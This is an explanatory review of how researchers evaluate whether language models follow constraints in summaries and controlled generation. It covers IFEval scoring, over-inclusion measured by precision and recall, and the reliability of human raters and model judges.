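# Evaluating instruction following in summarisation and controlled text generation

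## What does it mean to follow an instruction in a summary?

Language models write text in reply to written requests, and users often attach conditions to those requests, such as a length of fifty words, coverage of only the economic causes, or no mention of a given name. A model follows instructions when its output meets these conditions. Researchers call each condition a constraint, and they call writing text under stated constraints controlled generation. Summarisation, the condensing of a longer document, is a natural place to study instruction following because every summary selects from its source, and two readers of the same document may want different selections.

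Suppose a user pastes in a news article about a pay dispute and writes, "Summarise the union's objections in three sentences, under 60 words, in plain language." This request contains four constraints. "Under 60 words" limits length. "The union's objections" restricts content, so the summary should leave out the employer's offer, even though it may fill half the article. "In plain language" sets a style. "Three sentences" sets the structure, meaning how the text is divided into parts, and also affects length. A user who added "and don't name the chief executive" would also constrain the wording.

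These labels are conventions, and different researchers draw the lines in different places. For testing, it matters more how we can check whether an output complied. A program can check "under 60 words" by counting. It can usually check "three sentences" too, though full stops in abbreviations cause some trouble. But someone has to read the article to check whether each sentence reports an objection that the union really made. A program can only partly check for plain language, because formulas can score a text on word and sentence length, but a text made of short words can still be obscure.

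Even constraints that a program can check can be hard to score correctly. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants an email to end with the words "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, a reader would see that it followed the instruction, but a program that looks for an exact match would report a failure because of the asterisks that mark the bold type.

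A numeric score doesn't always show whether a summary followed an instruction. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2025) separates properties that should match an exact target, such as length, from properties where more is better, such as closeness to a topic. It measures topic closeness as the average similarity between the words of the summary and the topic words. Unlike a word limit, this score has no pass mark until someone chooses one. On one set of meeting transcripts, human-written summaries scored 0.796 and those of the model Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.800, which is weak evidence that the model kept to the topic better than the people did.

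### What the source text adds

A summary has to be judged against the document it condenses, unlike a poem without commas, which can be judged on its own. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, write the task as S ← f(D, I), where a system f takes a document D and an instruction I and returns a summary S. The summary can therefore fail by ignoring the instruction or by misreporting the document.

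Their own example shows the second failure. The article was about the decline of Ford's engine plant at Bridgend, and the instruction was to summarise the information about Ford in a timeline. GPT-4 returned a timeline with an entry for September 2021. The article mentioned a September but not 2021, which the model made up. The output followed the requested format but lacked faithfulness, which means that the source text supports everything the output states. The format may have contributed to the error, because timelines need dates.

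Summaries also have to leave things out. A few sentences on the history of the pay dispute might be welcome in an ordinary chat answer, but in the 60-word summary of the union's objections they take up space with something the user did not ask about. Liu and colleagues therefore had people rank summaries separately on missing information and on irrelevant information, both relative to the instruction, as well as on factual consistency and overall quality.

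A summary can contain the material a reader asked for and still include unrelated material. *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) tested for both by telling raters which person or organisation a summary was supposed to focus on. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy, meaning whether it gave accurate main information about that subject, and for overall relevance, with a penalty for unrelated content. When the subject was important to the article, an ordinary summariser that had received no request scored 3.8 for accuracy and the system that users could steer scored 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. On relevance, the ordinary summariser scored significantly lower, at 3.7 against 4.2, because its summaries included more than the reader wanted.

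An instruction also makes a summary easier to assess, at least in principle, because a stated need gives a criterion for judging it. Liu and colleagues argue that a request such as "summarise this article in a few sentences" is underconstrained because many different summaries would be good answers and there is no clear criterion for choosing among them.

### From control codes to plain requests

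Users have only fairly recently been able to state that need in ordinary words. In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017) steered a summariser with special codes. To control length, they sorted the training summaries into ten bins by length and put the code for the right bin in front of each article. The model learned to associate each code with a length, so a user could change the code to get a shorter or longer summary. To control content, they replaced each name in an article with a numbered code and put the code for the wanted person or place at the front. Another code set the style to that of either CNN or the Daily Mail.

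They also ran an early compliance test. For each of 100 articles, they requested every name in the first three sentences, one at a time, and checked whether the resulting summary mentioned it. The requested name appeared in 61% of summaries, compared with 15% for a baseline without the control. For names from anywhere in the article, the figures were 34% and 8%.

Users could only choose from predefined codes, so they could pick length bin 3 but could not ask for "under 60 words". He et al. relaxed this restriction by using keywords. During training, their system received words that also appeared in the human-written reference summary and learned to build summaries around them. Users could then enter any name, and control the length through the number of keywords. The requested name now appeared in 97.6% of summaries when it came from the article's first three sentences, and in 94.8% when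 it came from anywhere in the article.

Those rates need a baseline, because a compliance rate means little unless we know how often the same thing happens without a request. BART, the model underlying He and colleagues' system, mentioned 61.4% of the early names and 29.0% of all names with no request. So by 2020, a model with no information about the user's wishes could roughly match the score that had counted as control on a similar test in 2017.

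Old codes did not always work with stronger models, either. When He and colleagues applied the 2017 length markers to BART in 2020, the markers had almost no effect on length: the correlation between requested and actual length on news articles was −0.02. With keywords, it was 0.53. They also tried plain phrases, such as "a short summary is:", but these worked less well than keywords, and results depended heavily on the exact wording.

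Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MACSum*, took the trained approach about as far as it went. They hired people to write 8,333 summaries of 1,353 news articles and meeting excerpts, each to a given combination of up to five attributes:

- length (short, normal or long)
- extractiveness, meaning how much of the wording comes straight from the source text (normal, high or full)
- specificity, the density of names, numbers and other detail (normal or high)
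- topic
- speaker, for meetings only

Models then learned from labels such as "Length: Long" in front of the source text. To score control, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's summary ŷ with the human one y:

error = |f(ŷ) − f(y)| / (f(y) + ε)

Here f measures the attribute, such as the number of words, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the person wrote 50 words and the model wrote 60, the error is 0.2. The measure is sensible, but it depends on what the annotators took "short" to mean, which in the test data was about 34 words for news and 44 for meetings.

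Models such as GPT-3 removed the need for labels, since users could type what they wanted. They also made the usual way of scoring summaries unreliable. The standard metrics, such as ROUGE, measure how much a summary's words overlap with those of a reference. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) reports that systems trained to imitate the references beat GPT-3 on every such metric. But people preferred GPT-3's summaries, as *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) recounts. There is also usually no reference for a request that a user has just made up, so researchers needed tests that started from the request.

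### Checkers, raters and judges

Evaluators now use three methods. One is a checker, a fixed computer program that tests whether an output meets a constraint. For the union summary, it would count the words and sentences, return the same result every time, and cost almost nothing to run. But because it would check only length, it would also pass three short sentences about an unrelated subject, such as the weather.

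Human raters can read the article and decide whether the objections are the union's and whether the language is plain, but they are slow and expensive. In Liu and colleagues' study, ranking five summaries of one article took about half an hour. All the crowd workers who tried the qualification tests had near-perfect approval records on the platform, but only around 5% did well enough to be hired.

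A model judge is a language model that is given the instruction and the output (and, for summaries, ideally the source text) and assesses whether, or how well, the output complied. It costs little to run, as a checker does, and can also assess meaning, as a rater can, but its judgements of individual summaries do not always match people's.

Researchers often use code to check some constraints and a language model to judge others. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses code to score two test sets whose constraints can be verified that way. It uses GPT-4o-mini to judge a third, FollowBench, which sorts constraints into content, situation, style, format and example.

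### IFEval, the standard checker test

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 benchmarks for instruction following, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues at Google released in November 2023. It covers only what they call verifiable instructions, of which it has 25 types. These include minimum and maximum numbers of words and sentences, a set number of paragraphs or bullet points, required and forbidden keywords, a fixed closing phrase, all capitals, no commas, and output in a named language.

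They built the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic task such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to rephrase the rest. After a final edit by hand, they had 541 prompts.

Each response gets a strict and a loose verdict. The strict verdict comes from applying the checker to the response as it stands. The loose verdict comes from applying it to eight versions of the response, which are the original and every version made by deleting one or more of the asterisks used for bold and italics, the first line, and the last line. If any version passes, the response passes. For example, a model asked for a summary in under 60 words might open with the line "Here is a summary in under 60 words:" and then give a summary of 58 words. The full response has 66 words,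 so it fails the strict check but passes the loose one, and most users would agree with the loose verdict. But if the first line is part of the summary, deleting it can bring an overlong text under the limit and produce a false pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

Evaluators can also combine the verdicts in two ways. The per-constraint rate, which IFEval calls instruction-level accuracy, is the share of constraints met across all outputs. The all-pass rate, which IFEval calls prompt-level accuracy, is the share of outputs that meet every one of their constraints. The all-pass rate is the relevant measure for a user who needs every constraint met, and it can be much lower. If ten summaries each have three constraints and each summary breaks exactly one, the per-constraint rate is 67% and the all-pass rate is zero.

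The first results, from responses collected in August 2023 for PaLM 2 S and November 2023 for GPT-4, were as follows.

| IFEval rate | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| All-pass, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Per-constraint, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Per-constraint, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

These numbers are now out of date. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% in 2025. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which tracks published scores for 151 models, listed a best score of 96.8 in November 2026. LFM3-1.7B was just below it with 96.7, and Sarvam-105B had a strict all-pass rate of 96.5%. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is very small by current standards. When a model that small scores near the top, the test no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

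Small differences between top scores mean even less than they seem to, because developers do not all report the same rate. For LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, an earlier model in the LFM series, the description on Ollama, a site that distributes models, gives the average of all four rates. Averaged that way, GPT-4's 2023 score would be 81.3 instead of 76.9 for the same responses. The same description lists scores for the small LFM model of 86.2 on IFEval and 47.3 on IFBench, a newer test with less familiar constraints.

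IFEval has a more basic problem than saturation as a test of summarisation. Most of its prompts are requests for other kinds of writing, such as essays, poems and emails, and several of the requests for summaries include no text to summarise. One is for the gist of an article about the dress sense of football managers, but it includes only the headline. The model must also repeat the request first and keep the whole response to 45 words. The repetition takes 32 words, which leaves 13 for the summary. Another requires at least 300 words on the Wikipedia page of Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with three highlighted sections and no commas, but it includes only a link to the page.

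Some developers have partly fixed the scoring. In *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, a response scores zero if it is incoherent, endlessly repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. This rule catches gibberish of the right length, but a fluent 300-word account of Raymond III's life with the wrong battles would still get full marks if it had no commas and included the three highlights.

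## Do summaries give what was asked for and nothing more?

A summary of a union's objections should contain all of them and nothing else. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested models' summaries for both completeness and relevance, using a dataset called InstruSum. They chose complex BBC news articles of about 1,000 to 1,200 words and wrote requests that a reader might plausibly make, producing 100 article-request pairs. Some requests specify only content, such as the notable figures of the Prohibition era. Others also specify a format, such as the history of a gold mine in bullet points.

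Four OpenAI models each wrote one summary per pair. The researchers produced a fifth by editing a model's draft only where they considered it necessary. Three crowd workers then ranked the five summaries on overall quality, missing information and irrelevant information. They also marked any passage that seemed to contradict the article, and the researchers checked those passages.

The guidelines required workers to judge relevance strictly. In one example, the request was for what a doctor had said after an earthquake. The summary's last sentence mentioned the doctor's home city, and it counted as irrelevant even though it was about the right person.

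Liu and colleagues turned the ranks into scores from 1 to 5. A summary starts with 5 points and loses one for each summary ranked above it, so two summaries tied for second both score 4. Higher is better in every column below.

| Summary by | Overall quality | Missing information | Irrelevant information | No factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 3.44 | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 71% |
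| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.90 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 86% |
| Model draft, edited by a person | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 86% |

GPT-4 did best of the four models on every measure, but 14% of its summaries contained a factual error. Many of the errors were subtle. For example, one article said a mining company had obtained planning permission "by 2013", but the summary said "in 2013". The human editors did not improve on GPT-4's error rate, perhaps because mistakes like this are easy to miss.

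Irrelevant information was the only measure on which the edited summaries beat GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues concluded that leaving out irrelevant material was the hardest part of the task for models. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the gap is 0.15 points and the edited summaries started from drafts by three different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing. Comparing each draft with its edited version is more informative. The edited version did better on irrelevant information in 30% of cases and worse in 20%, with the rest tied. On missing information, it did better in 24% and worse in 29%. The editors mostly deleted text, which removed some padding but apparently also some material the raters wanted.

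Because the scores come from ranks, they also don't measure how many summaries contained irrelevant material. If all five summaries of an article were equally off topic, all five would get the top score. The scores do show that the models failed in different ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better than text-davinci-002 at including what the user wanted, but worse at leaving out irrelevant material.

The models did respond to the requests, which changed the text far more than chance variation did. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write general summaries of the same articles, and measured how many two-word sequences these shared with the requested ones. The overlap score was 19, compared with 43 for two separate attempts at the same request. With GPT-4 as the judge, the requested summary was rated better than the general one 97% of the time. However, GPT-4 was judging its own work, and the same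 study found that its ratings of individual summaries often differed from people's.

The near tie between GPT-4 and the edited summaries is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' view that GPT-4 was close to human level, because the editors were told to change little and left 37% of the drafts untouched. A person who wrote from scratch might have done better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five models on five datasets, and the human ones do better on informativeness and faithfulness. Their lead grew when the comparison used controlled human summaries, which were meant to rule out models having already seen the published ones. These were general summaries, however, so the result doesn't show how well people follow a specific request.

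### Polite additions

The rates in InstruSum are for models from 2022 and 2023. Later studies have used other datasets, so they can confirm the pattern on newer models but not the 14% error rate or the exact scores. The best-supported part of the pattern is that models tend to add unrequested material.

Nishida, Nishida and Saito (2026), in *InstructSum*, tested six families of language models on a dataset with 3,309 types of instruction. (The dataset is unrelated to the similarly named InstruSum.) They found that the models gave polite and helpful responses that contained irrelevant information, went beyond the instruction and were not concise.

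The dataset suits this question because it has several instructions for the same source text. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2023) described its construction in an earlier Japanese paper, also called *InstructSum*. They used the introductions of Wikipedia articles as model summaries and the rest of each article as the source text. To find introductions that followed a common pattern, they grouped articles whose titles differed by a single word, such as "Climate change in Utah" and the equivalent pages for other states.

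Crowd workers then read five introductions from each group and worked out what they had in common. If one mentioned Donald Trump and another Joe Biden, the worker might write an instruction to give the president's name. The instruction specified an order if the items always came in the same order, and it was conditional if an item appeared in only some of the introductions. Each group had five instruction sentences, and the workers marked which sentences of each introduction answered which instruction.

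The researchers combined these sentences cumulatively, so the first version of a request contains only the first sentence, the second contains the first two, and so on up to five. For an article about a Fujifilm camera, the first sentence asks what kind of camera it is, the second when the company announced it, and the third what features it has. A good answer to the first version therefore has to leave out the announcement date, which the second version requires. This gave 24,344 target summaries for 8,993 source texts.

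Given the first version, a small model that the team trained on this data described the camera in one sentence as a mirrorless digital camera from Fujifilm. Given all three sentences, it added the date and the features, but also the option to buy the camera with or without a lens, which is debatable as a feature.

The workers derived the instructions from existing introductions, so the instructions reflect what Wikipedia editors usually write rather than what a reader needed to know. A model can also score fairly well by learning how these introductions are usually written. When the 2023 team trained a model without instructions, its word overlap with the target summaries was 38.4 out of 100, compared with 45.6 for the same model trained with them.

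Models make similar additions outside summarisation. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) examines answers to technical questions about the languages engineers use to describe computer chips. It classes 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the human answers accepted as solutions. The models usually gave the core answer but added alternative solutions and background.

One plausible cause of padding is that people prefer complete answers. In InstruSum, the raters' rankings for overall quality agreed more closely with their rankings for missing information (0.61) than with those for irrelevant information (0.41). Developers train models partly on human preferences between answers, so if people penalise omissions more than padding, models will learn to pad. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

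### Measuring what should have been left out

Measuring over-inclusion properly requires a list of what an answer could have included but shouldn't have. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, October 2026) provides such lists for the 1,024 questions in its benchmark, PerspectiveBench. The benchmark tests explanation rather than summarisation, but it is the sharpest test so far of whether models stay within the scope of a request.

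A perspective here means a type of explanation. A student who has to explain the fall of Rome through internal causes does not want an account of the invasions, however accurate. An unwanted explanation is harder for a checker to detect than a forbidden word, because it may use much the same vocabulary as the wanted one.

Kim and Kim started from free textbooks in physics, biology and history. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the text into sentences that each state one fact, and clustering software to group related sentences into concepts, such as "Military Decay" and "Fall of Western Rome". Gemini then listed every possible link between promising pairs of concepts. A chain of one to three links is a path, which represents one valid explanation. Three one-link paths connect military decay to the fall of the empire, through external invasion, political collapse and economic collapse.

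Gemini next grouped the paths by type of explanation and wrote a question for each group. Political and economic collapse are internal causes, so they are the target paths for a question about Rome's internal breakdown. External invasion is a distractor path, meaning it is true and relevant to the subject but outside the request. The average question has 2.16 target paths and 3.08 distractor paths. Software that measures similarity of meaning scored the distractors about as close to the questions as the targets, so a model can't filter them out by topic alone.

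A model judge goes through the list and decides which paths the answer reproduces in full. If T is the set of target paths and A is the set of paths found in the answer, then:

precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|

Precision is the share of the answer's explanations that the user requested. Recall is the share of the requested explanations that the answer contains. Suppose a model answers the Rome question with political collapse, economic collapse and the invasions. Its recall is 100% because it covers both requested explanations, but its precision is 67% because only two of its three explanations were requested. An answer with only economic collapse and the invasions would score 50% on both. Kim and Kim also combine precision and recall into one score, the harmonic mean, which is 80% for the first answer and 50% for the second.

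The ten models tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. On the simplest questions, whose paths have a single link, nine of the ten recalled between 91% and 98% of the requested explanations, but their precision was only between 43% and 53%. These questions usually have just one target path, so a typical answer gave the requested explanation and roughly one other. The smallest model, Gemma3-4B, did worse on both measures.

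Across all the questions, an answer that included every valid explanation would have a precision of 41.4%, and one that picked explanations at random would average about the same. GPT-5's precision was 39.6% when it was given only the question, so there is little sign that it was selecting at all. No model's combined score beat the 57.6 that the all-inclusive answer would get, although that hypothetical answer has the advantage of unlimited length.

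### Why better documents and shorter answers did not help

An obvious remedy is to give the model only the facts it needs. Kim and Kim supplied documents that contained the facts for the target paths and told the models to use nothing else. In another setting, they added an equal number of documents for the distractor paths. This setting is closer to summarisation, because a source text normally includes material the user doesn't want. The results for GPT-5 were as follows, with length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process).

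| What GPT-5 received | Precision | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 39.6% | 68.6% | 487 |
| Question with target and distractor documents | 45.9% | 79.7% | 346 |
| Question with target documents only | 48.8% | 78.8% | 237 |
| Target documents and an order to exclude other perspectives | 52.3% | 80.4% | 255 |

With the ideal documents, GPT-5's answers were half as long, but their precision rose by only nine points. Across the ten models, answers became 29.5% shorter on average. They also became better grounded. For GPT-5, the share of claims that the target facts supported rose from 35% to 68%, so the models had evidently used the documents. But they mostly fitted several explanations into less space instead of dropping the unrequested ones, so a word limit might not have helped either.

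Two things may explain this. First, about a third of GPT-5's claims still had no support in the documents, so the model was probably using what it had learned in training despite being told not to. Second, the same facts can fit more than one perspective. Target and distractor paths can contain the same concepts and differ only in how they connect them. For example, one biology question was about the order of steps in a process, but the answer also explained their purpose, and the same facts could be used for both.

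Explicitly telling the models to leave out other perspectives raised GPT-5's precision by 3.5 points but lowered it for the other three models. Showing the models an example of a well-focused answer made almost no difference to GPT-5 and made the other three worse. GPT-5's precision fell from 48.5% at low reasoning effort to 43.7% at high effort.

Real search results were worse than the ideal documents. When Kim and Kim used two standard search methods to find passages in the textbooks, fewer than half of the retrieved passages belonged to the requested perspective. All three models given these passages had lower precision than with no documents.

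Human annotators agreed with the model judge on 82.7% of 220 decisions about whether an answer contained a path. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave somewhat lower precision scores but found the same imbalance between precision and recall. The distractors are a bigger worry for the reliability of these scores, because people might disagree about what lies outside a request. Three annotators reviewed 180 questions, and all three agreed about the distractors in 73% of them. Precision was no better on those questions, so ambiguous items are unlikely to explain the result.

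But no one has measured how well human experts do. Many of the questions say "focusing on" a certain relationship, which a person might well read as a request to emphasise it rather than exclude everything else. The prompt did tell the models to focus exclusively on the requested perspective, so their instructions were clearer than the questions alone suggest. Still, we can't assume that a historian would score 100%. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since GPT-5.6 Terra served only as a judge.

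### One aspect at a time

The same two measures work for summaries if there is a reference that contains only the requested content. Aspect-based summaries are a convenient case, because each covers one fixed part of a document. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TRACSUM*, used 500 abstracts of clinical trials on melanoma, a skin cancer. For each abstract, a model had to write separate summaries of seven aspects:

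- aims
- intervention
- outcomes
- participants
- medicine
- duration of treatment
- side effects

If the abstract did not mention an aspect, the right answer was "Unknown". Mistral Large drafted the reference summaries. Six annotators rated them and rewrote the 21% that scored poorly or that they disagreed about.

Software scores a new summary by splitting it and the reference into single claims. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the summary supports, and precision is the share of the summary's claims that the reference supports. Seven of the eight models tested had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o had 74.0% recall and 66.2% precision, and Gemma3-27B had 64.6% recall and 57.7% precision. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, with 59.2% recall and 63.6% precision.

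These models also tended to go beyond the requested aspect, but the gap was at most eight points, far smaller than in PerspectiveBench. A short abstract gives a model much less extra material to include than everything it knows about Rome. Factual errors and measurement error also lower precision, so over-inclusion doesn't account for the whole shortfall. In one case, the scoring software failed to match two statements about the same 533 patients because one also named the drugs they had received.

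Chu and colleagues suggest that models include unrequested content because they can see the whole abstract, but their own experiment supports this only slightly. They trained a system that first picks out the sentences relevant to an aspect and then summarises them. When the summarising model saw only those sentences, its precision was 68.4% and its recall was 67.1%. When it also saw the full abstract, its precision was 67.2% and its recall was 79.8%. Hiding the rest of the abstract therefore removed a lot of wanted content but very little unwanted content, although the system did not always pick the right sentences.

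Some aspects are also harder to separate than others. With the full abstract, the trained system had a precision of 81.4% for the duration of treatment but only 51.0% for the intervention and 48.7% for the outcomes. Duration was easier partly because most abstracts didn't mention it, so "Unknown" was often correct. Interventions may be difficult because one sentence can give the treatment, the dose and the number of weeks, which belong to three different aspects.

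Models can select too much text even when they don't have to write any. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) tested how a model marked the passages of a document relevant to a query. In about 72% of the documents, the model marked more text than human assessors had. Its precision tended to be low when only a small part of a document was relevant, especially if the document was long. Requests for a summary of one aspect usually involve such documents.

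A related failure occurs when the user asks for something that the source text doesn't contain. *CARPAS* (2025) reports that models given a list of aspects tended to produce roughly as many summaries as there were listed aspects, including for aspects that were irrelevant or absent. These models were following instructions in a narrow sense, but a useful summary would have included a note that the text did not cover those aspects.

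### Long sources and omissions

With long sources, leaving things out becomes the main problem instead. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases. The documents for each case ran from about 32,000 tokens to about 512,000, the length of several novels. The prompt listed 26 kinds of information to include where they applied, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. They compared the results with summaries written by legal experts.

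Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3% on the listed items. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten percentage points higher than recall, so their summaries were more accurate than complete. The models handled simple items such as the filing date well but often missed rare or complicated ones such as settlements and related cases.

This is consistent with the earlier results, because the tasks differ in how much the user wants. It is easy to cover one aspect of a 320-token abstract and also easy to include too much, whereas 26 items scattered over dozens of court documents are hard to cover at all. Even with the longer list, about 18% of the text in summaries by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 dealt with other matters, compared with 11% in the experts' summaries. But 78% of the experts' summaries also contained facts outside the list, such as the current status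 of the case, so it would be unfair to count all such additions as failures.

The ECIR 2026 conference abstract *Towards Quantitative Summarization Evaluation* also reports that performance declined substantially once the source exceeded 16,000 tokens. Its test, SumBench, combines goal-oriented instructions with sources of up to 32,000 tokens from several fields. Timelines and summaries of a whole document tended to be incomplete, while tasks that required more reasoning produced more factual errors.

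Models seem able to recognise the information that their summaries omit. When Dou and colleagues had models extract the listed items from the case documents chunk by chunk, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the best models' summaries.

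## Can human raters and model judges tell whether a summary complied?

A checker can't tell whether a summary covers the union's objections and nothing else, so content scores depend on verdicts from people or other models. Both can be wrong, and people don't always agree on the right verdict.

In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following*, Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) measured how far people agree when they judge summaries. They built a dataset called riSum from 100 texts, most of them under 500 words, drawn from ten kinds of source, including work emails, BBC news, Reddit posts and Yelp reviews. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each text. GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 then each wrote a summary for each of the 300 instructions, giving 900 summaries. At least three people judged whether each summary followed its instruction (yes or no) and rated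 how well it did so from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strictly).

One of the instructions, which asked for the purpose of an agreement mentioned in an email, shows how raters can differ. A PaLM model correctly answered that the agreement was to move some equipment, but GPT-3.5 answered that the email did not specify a purpose. GPT-3.5's answer is on topic and brief, as the user wanted, but false. A rater who counts an attempt as following the instruction might pass it, while one who requires a correct answer would not.

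To measure agreement, Skopek and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is how much raters of the same summary disagreed. D_expected is how much they would have disagreed if all the ratings were shuffled at random among the summaries. Perfect agreement gives 1 (or 100%), and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Every mismatch counts the same on the yes/no question, but the 1-to-5 question uses the squared difference between ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

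Over the whole dataset, alpha was 54% for the yes/no question and only 11% for the rating. Raters agreed on the yes/no question more often than an alpha of 54% might suggest. About 87% of the verdicts were "yes", so shuffled verdicts would have disagreed only about 23% of the time, and an alpha of 54% implies that two raters disagreed on about 11% of summaries. But that is almost as large as the failure rate the raters were supposed to measure, since only about 13% of the verdicts were "no".

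The same summaries also scored much higher on the yes-or-no question than on the 1-to-5 rating. Raters said "yes" for 81% to 94% of summaries, depending on the model. When Skopek and colleagues rescaled the 1-to-5 ratings to run from 0 to 100%, the averages were 61% to 74%. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both questions, with 94% for following the instruction and 74% for how well it did so, which is a little under 4 out of 5. A summary with all the union's objections and one stray sentence about the employer's offer could reasonably get a "yes" and a 3. The three models ranked in the same order on both questions, so either would do for choosing a model, but a reader who saw only the 94% would think there was little left to improve.

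### Easier questions for people

Liu and colleagues also had trouble with ratings in InstruSum, the dataset of requested summaries of BBC articles. Agreement on a rating scale was low, so they switched to rankings. Alpha for overall quality was 0.26 for the full rankings and 0.44 when they converted the rankings into comparisons of two summaries. In these comparisons, people agreed less about irrelevant information (0.26) than about missing information (0.37), which is a reason for caution about the small differences in padding between systems. Agreement on factual errors was only 0.07, partly because errors were rare. The researchers checked the workers' error annotations and found 88.4% of them accurate.

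People agree much more when someone first breaks the instruction into separate constraints. In *MCJudgeBench*, a test of model judges by Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), three people labelled constraints as met, partly met or not met. On the tenth of the data that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic on which 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The outputs were answers to general instructions rather than summaries of news articles, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense because "Does the text consist of exactly two sentences?" leaves much less room for personal judgement than "How good is this summary?"

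Training and clear differences between summaries probably help raters agree too. In Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues' *LLM-ReSum* (2026), three trained graduate students compared first drafts of summaries with revised versions, with an alpha of 0.78. They judged general quality, not compliance, and preferred the revised version in 89% of cases, so most of the choices may have been easy.

### Three ways to get a score from a judge

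Researchers test a model judge by having it assess outputs that people have already rated and comparing its assessments with theirs. This meta-evaluation can't be more reliable than the human ratings behind it. Skopek and colleagues used riSum to test three ways of getting a score from PaLM 2.

One was to calculate an expected rating. The model reads the document, the instruction and the summary, but it doesn't write a verdict. A program instead reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible rating and takes the weighted average:

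expected rating = Σ r × p(r)

If the model assigns a probability of one half to a rating of 4 and one half to a rating of 5, the summary scores 4.5. This method needs no repeated runs, and the score reflects the model's uncertainty. Another method showed the model three rated examples, had it write a rating seven times and averaged the results. In the most elaborate method, three copies of the model each gave a rating with a short reason, read one another's reasons and tried to agree within three rounds.

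Skopek and colleagues compared these methods with ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, and with BLEURT, a trained model that estimates how close a summary is in meaning to a reference. GPT-4 or a large PaLM 2 model wrote the references. The results below show how often a method gave a higher score to a summary that most raters had accepted than to one they had rejected. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Accepted summary scored higher |
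|---|---|
| Large PaLM 2, average of seven ratings | 81.7% |
| ROUGE, GPT-4 references | 79.5% |
| BLEURT, GPT-4 references | 78.5% |
| Large PaLM 2, expected rating | 77.8% |
| BLEURT, PaLM 2 references | 71.8% |
| ROUGE, PaLM 2 references | 71.1% |
| Large PaLM 2, three copies debating | 67.1% |
| Number of words | 42.2% |

The standard errors are about two points, so the top methods are roughly equal. The judge's main advantage is that it needs no reference. PaLM 2 was also more useful as a judge than as a writer of references for ROUGE or BLEURT. Debate did worse than simple averaging, and asking the judge for reasons lowered its result from 81.7% to 75.0%. Word count scored below 50%, so raters were, if anything, slightly more likely to accept short summaries.

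ROUGE did well here on short source texts, with references that a strong model had written for each instruction, but it may not do as well elsewhere. On summaries of long scientific papers, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.61 between people's accuracy ratings and BLEU, another measure of shared wording.

### Better at ranking models than summaries

Liu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of judges on requested summaries, testing 40 combinations of 11 models and four judging methods. In three of the methods, the judge ranked all five summaries at once, compared two at a time, or gave each a score from 1 to 5. The fourth used the probability that the model would call the summary good, which was not available for some OpenAI models.

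Liu and colleagues measured agreement with people in two ways. The system-level correlation shows whether the judge put the five systems in the same order as people did, after averaging over all 100 requests. The summary-level correlation shows whether it put the five summaries of a single article in the same order. Both use Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. These are some of the results for overall quality:

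| Judge and method | Ranking systems | Ranking summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023), two at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), two at a time | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), scores from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), all five at once | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023), two at a time | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, scores from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

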